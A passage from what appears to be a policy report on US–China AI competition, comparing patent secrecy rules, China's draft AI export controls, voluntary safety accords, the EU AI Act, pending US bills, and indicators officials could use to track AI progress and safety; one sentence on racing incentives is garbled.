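Selective filing hides even more, because a regulator cannot assume that a company with no patent on something is not working on it. Requiring patent offices to publish sooner would not help and might lead companies to file even less. A legal duty to report certain capabilities directly to a regulator would be faster and could cover research that a company never intends to patent.

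### Secrecy orders and security reviews

Security officials can see some inventions well before the public does. Under section 181 of the US Patent Act, the USPTO lets defence agencies inspect applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can keep renewing it. The owner can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, across all technologies.

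The United States also controls where inventors file. Someone who makes an invention there needs a licence to file abroad until six months after filing a US application. The USPTO routinely grants the licence.

China also requires anyone who wants to file abroad for an invention made in China to first ask CNIPA for a confidentiality review, under Article 19 of its Patent Law. An applicant who skips the review cannot get a valid Chinese patent for the invention. A company whose engineers in Beijing and Seattle invent something together may have to meet both countries' requirements before it files anywhere.

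These rules control disclosure but do not affect the pace of research. A secrecy order on a new method of automated hacking could delay its spread, but it would also hide the method from outside researchers who might have designed a defence. An American developer that never files an application cannot receive a secrecy order under section 181, so the system misses the training methods that developers most want to protect.

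### Would China's export controls cover a published patent?

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence to export the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Public comments closed on 15 November. The licence rules are not yet in force, but companies already have to register exports of any listed technology.

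The restricted items include the core technology of large models, such as their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

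No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four released Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters.

The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open source, academic papers "or other means", according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, an English-language article in the state newspaper Global Times. Neither the article nor the statement by China's Ministry of Commerce mentions patents. The exemption probably covers what a published patent discloses, since that is as public as a paper.

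The ministry seems to use "public domain" to mean publicly available, whoever holds the rights, because it counts open-source software as being in the public domain, and that software usually has an owner. Some doubt remains about whether patented inventions qualify, because they have owners and lawyers often use the phrase for things that nobody owns.

The registration rule expressly covers transfers and licences of intellectual property to foreign parties, as etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that Chinese law treats patent assignments and licences as technology exports. An American engineer can read a published Chinese patent without anyone registering anything, but if the engineer's employer wants to license it, the Chinese owner may have to register the deal first and, once the rules are final, may need permission. Unpublished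 know-how that comes with the licence would not be exempt.

This would complicate any Chinese membership of SAIL. A Chinese developer that joined would be licensing its patents to foreign companies, so the Chinese government might have a say in whether it joined, even if SAIL welcomed the developer.

### Do the export controls slow anything down?

The Ministry of Commerce presents the controls as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. They apply only to technology that leaves China, so they don't limit what a company can train at home. Foreign customers can keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface.

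Registration appears quick so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which relays a post from a state broadcaster's account. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source releases.

The draft export control is meant to make AI safer, but it could also rush some developers. It exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. There is no evidence yet that any company has cut its testing short as a result.

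In the longer term, the 2-trillion-parameter limit may influence how Chinese developers design models. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and would need a licence to transfer their core technology abroad. A smaller developer might keep its model just below 2 trillion parameters to avoid this requirement, which would not necessarily make the model less dangerous.

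### Rules about safety

The table compares the main rules that deal with safety more directly. A rule's legal force matters less if the rule covers only some competitors, because a developer that must follow it may fall behind one that doesn't have to.

| Rule | Legal force | Whom it reaches | What it asks for | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Voluntary | Six American companies | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | No |
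| Paris Call, November 2026 | Voluntary | Six countries and ten companies, none of them Chinese | Shared evaluations, incident reports, ways to shut models down | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Risk assessment, testing, security, incident reports | Not directly, but the EU can restrict sales |
| Pending US bills | Not yet law | Developers of frontier models | Evaluations and government power to block dangerous models | Some would allow it |

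President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the results and makes sure problems are fixed. These steps could increase safety work at a company that did not already take them.

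The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. For now, a company that ignores a bad audit risks its reputation but faces no penalty under the accord.

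Trump also told the audience that there would be one winner and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. In the race models, that belief makes competitors cut corners. A company that believes it has more reason to hurry, and in Gan's model audits alone do not slow a race.

Six countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the accord, while Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting. The US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting,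 but the United States did not sign.

The Paris Call goes further on disclosure. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to let qualified outside experts evaluate their systems and to build ways to interrupt them. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

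Clearer liability rules could do more than most of these promises, since they would make a company pay for damage to people outside the race. But the governments have so far only agreed to work on them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions.

### A review process that outsiders cannot read

The US government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as serving both innovation and security. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but kept the framework private.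 Smaller developers were unhappy about this.

In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier systems. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) campaigns for AI regulation.

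Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would be less useful if developers could train their models to pass it, and publishing it might give attackers ideas. But the government could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the consequences of failing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to hold back when they can see that their rivals are holding back too. A review can't reassure rivals in this way if only the government and one developer know about it.

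### Rules with legal force

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these rules that already applies to companies from both countries. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, restricting their sale and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

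The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese models have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put them above the EU's threshold but below China's, though China's draft would still cover some of them because of their size or ranking.

The EU can delay or stop a launch in its own market, which gives developers a financial reason to prepare, but it cannot directly stop a Californian or Chinese company from training a model and releasing it at home. The EU's AI Act also exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so developers could race for a long time at that stage.

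The US Congress is considering three major proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

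If a developer needs approval before releasing a model, it can keep training its next model and use the current one inside the company while it waits. A limit on growth in capability would slow the research itself, but regulators would have to measure capability reliably enough to enforce it. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but it would slow progress less as developers learned to do more with the same chips.

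### The problem of slowing down alone

A limit that applied only to American developers would gradually reduce their lead. Suppose the lead is nine months, the middle of Amodei's range. If American developers worked at three quarters of their usual speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear after three years. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, because there would be less to copy.

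A three-year lead is enough time to do a lot of safety research or to negotiate with China, and it means the United States could adopt a limit without waiting for a treaty. But the United States would probably abandon the limit before the lead ran out, and Chinese officials who expected this would have less reason to agree to a limit of their own.

As a modest first step, China and the United States were making progress in October on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Such a system could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither side would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI, so it could not by itself support an agreement to slow down. It would at least give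 them a working channel and some practice in using it.

### Indicators for officials

Patents help officials answer some questions, mostly about industry, but they are nearly useless for the questions that matter most to safety, so officials need other indicators for those.

| Question | Best indicator | Use of patents |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are the strongest models? | Outside tests of released and unreleased models | None |
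| How far ahead is one country? | Months until the other country matches a given level on the same tests | None |
| How fast is development moving? | Repeated tests inside companies, with the computing power used for research | None |
| Is safety work keeping up? | Staff time and computing power spent on safety, and serious problems still open at release | Very little |
| Do safeguards work? | Incident reports and success rates of outside attacks | Ideas for what to test |
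| Where are companies trying to apply AI? | Surveys of use, with patent families by industry | Useful |
| Do companies expect to sell an invention abroad? | Foreign sales, with international patent families | Useful |
| Are patents keeping competitors out? | Lawsuits, licence fees and companies that abandon a product | Essential |

The number of months between comparable models measures a lead better than a percentage gap on one benchmark. If an American model reaches a certain level in January and a Chinese model reaches it in September, the lead at that level was eight months. However, this measure describes only past leads, and it misses unreleased models unless outside evaluators can test them. The auditors in the White House Accord could supply some of the missing results if companies let them publish.

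Indicators of safety work need the same caution as patent counts. If a regulator rewarded companies for the number of days they spent testing, companies could run the same easy tests for longer. A count of unresolved problems would be harder to manipulate, but a company could keep it low by not looking for problems. Outside testers should therefore choose some of the tests, and officials should change the tests from time to time.

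Officials who use patent figures should give the year, the type of patent and how the source assigns it to a country. For example, Scherer reports that China holds 74% of the AI patents filed from 2010 to 2024, but Stanford HAI's 74% refers to patents granted in 2024 alone. An official who relied on Scherer's figure would think that China's lead was much older than it is.

If a rival country's AI patents rise sharply, officials should first check for a single large filer such as SoftBank, old filing dates, and changes in subsidies or targets. If none of these explains the rise, officials may have good reason to ask how the rival's factories and power companies are using AI. They would have reason to worry about the rival's strongest models only if those models' test results had also improved.
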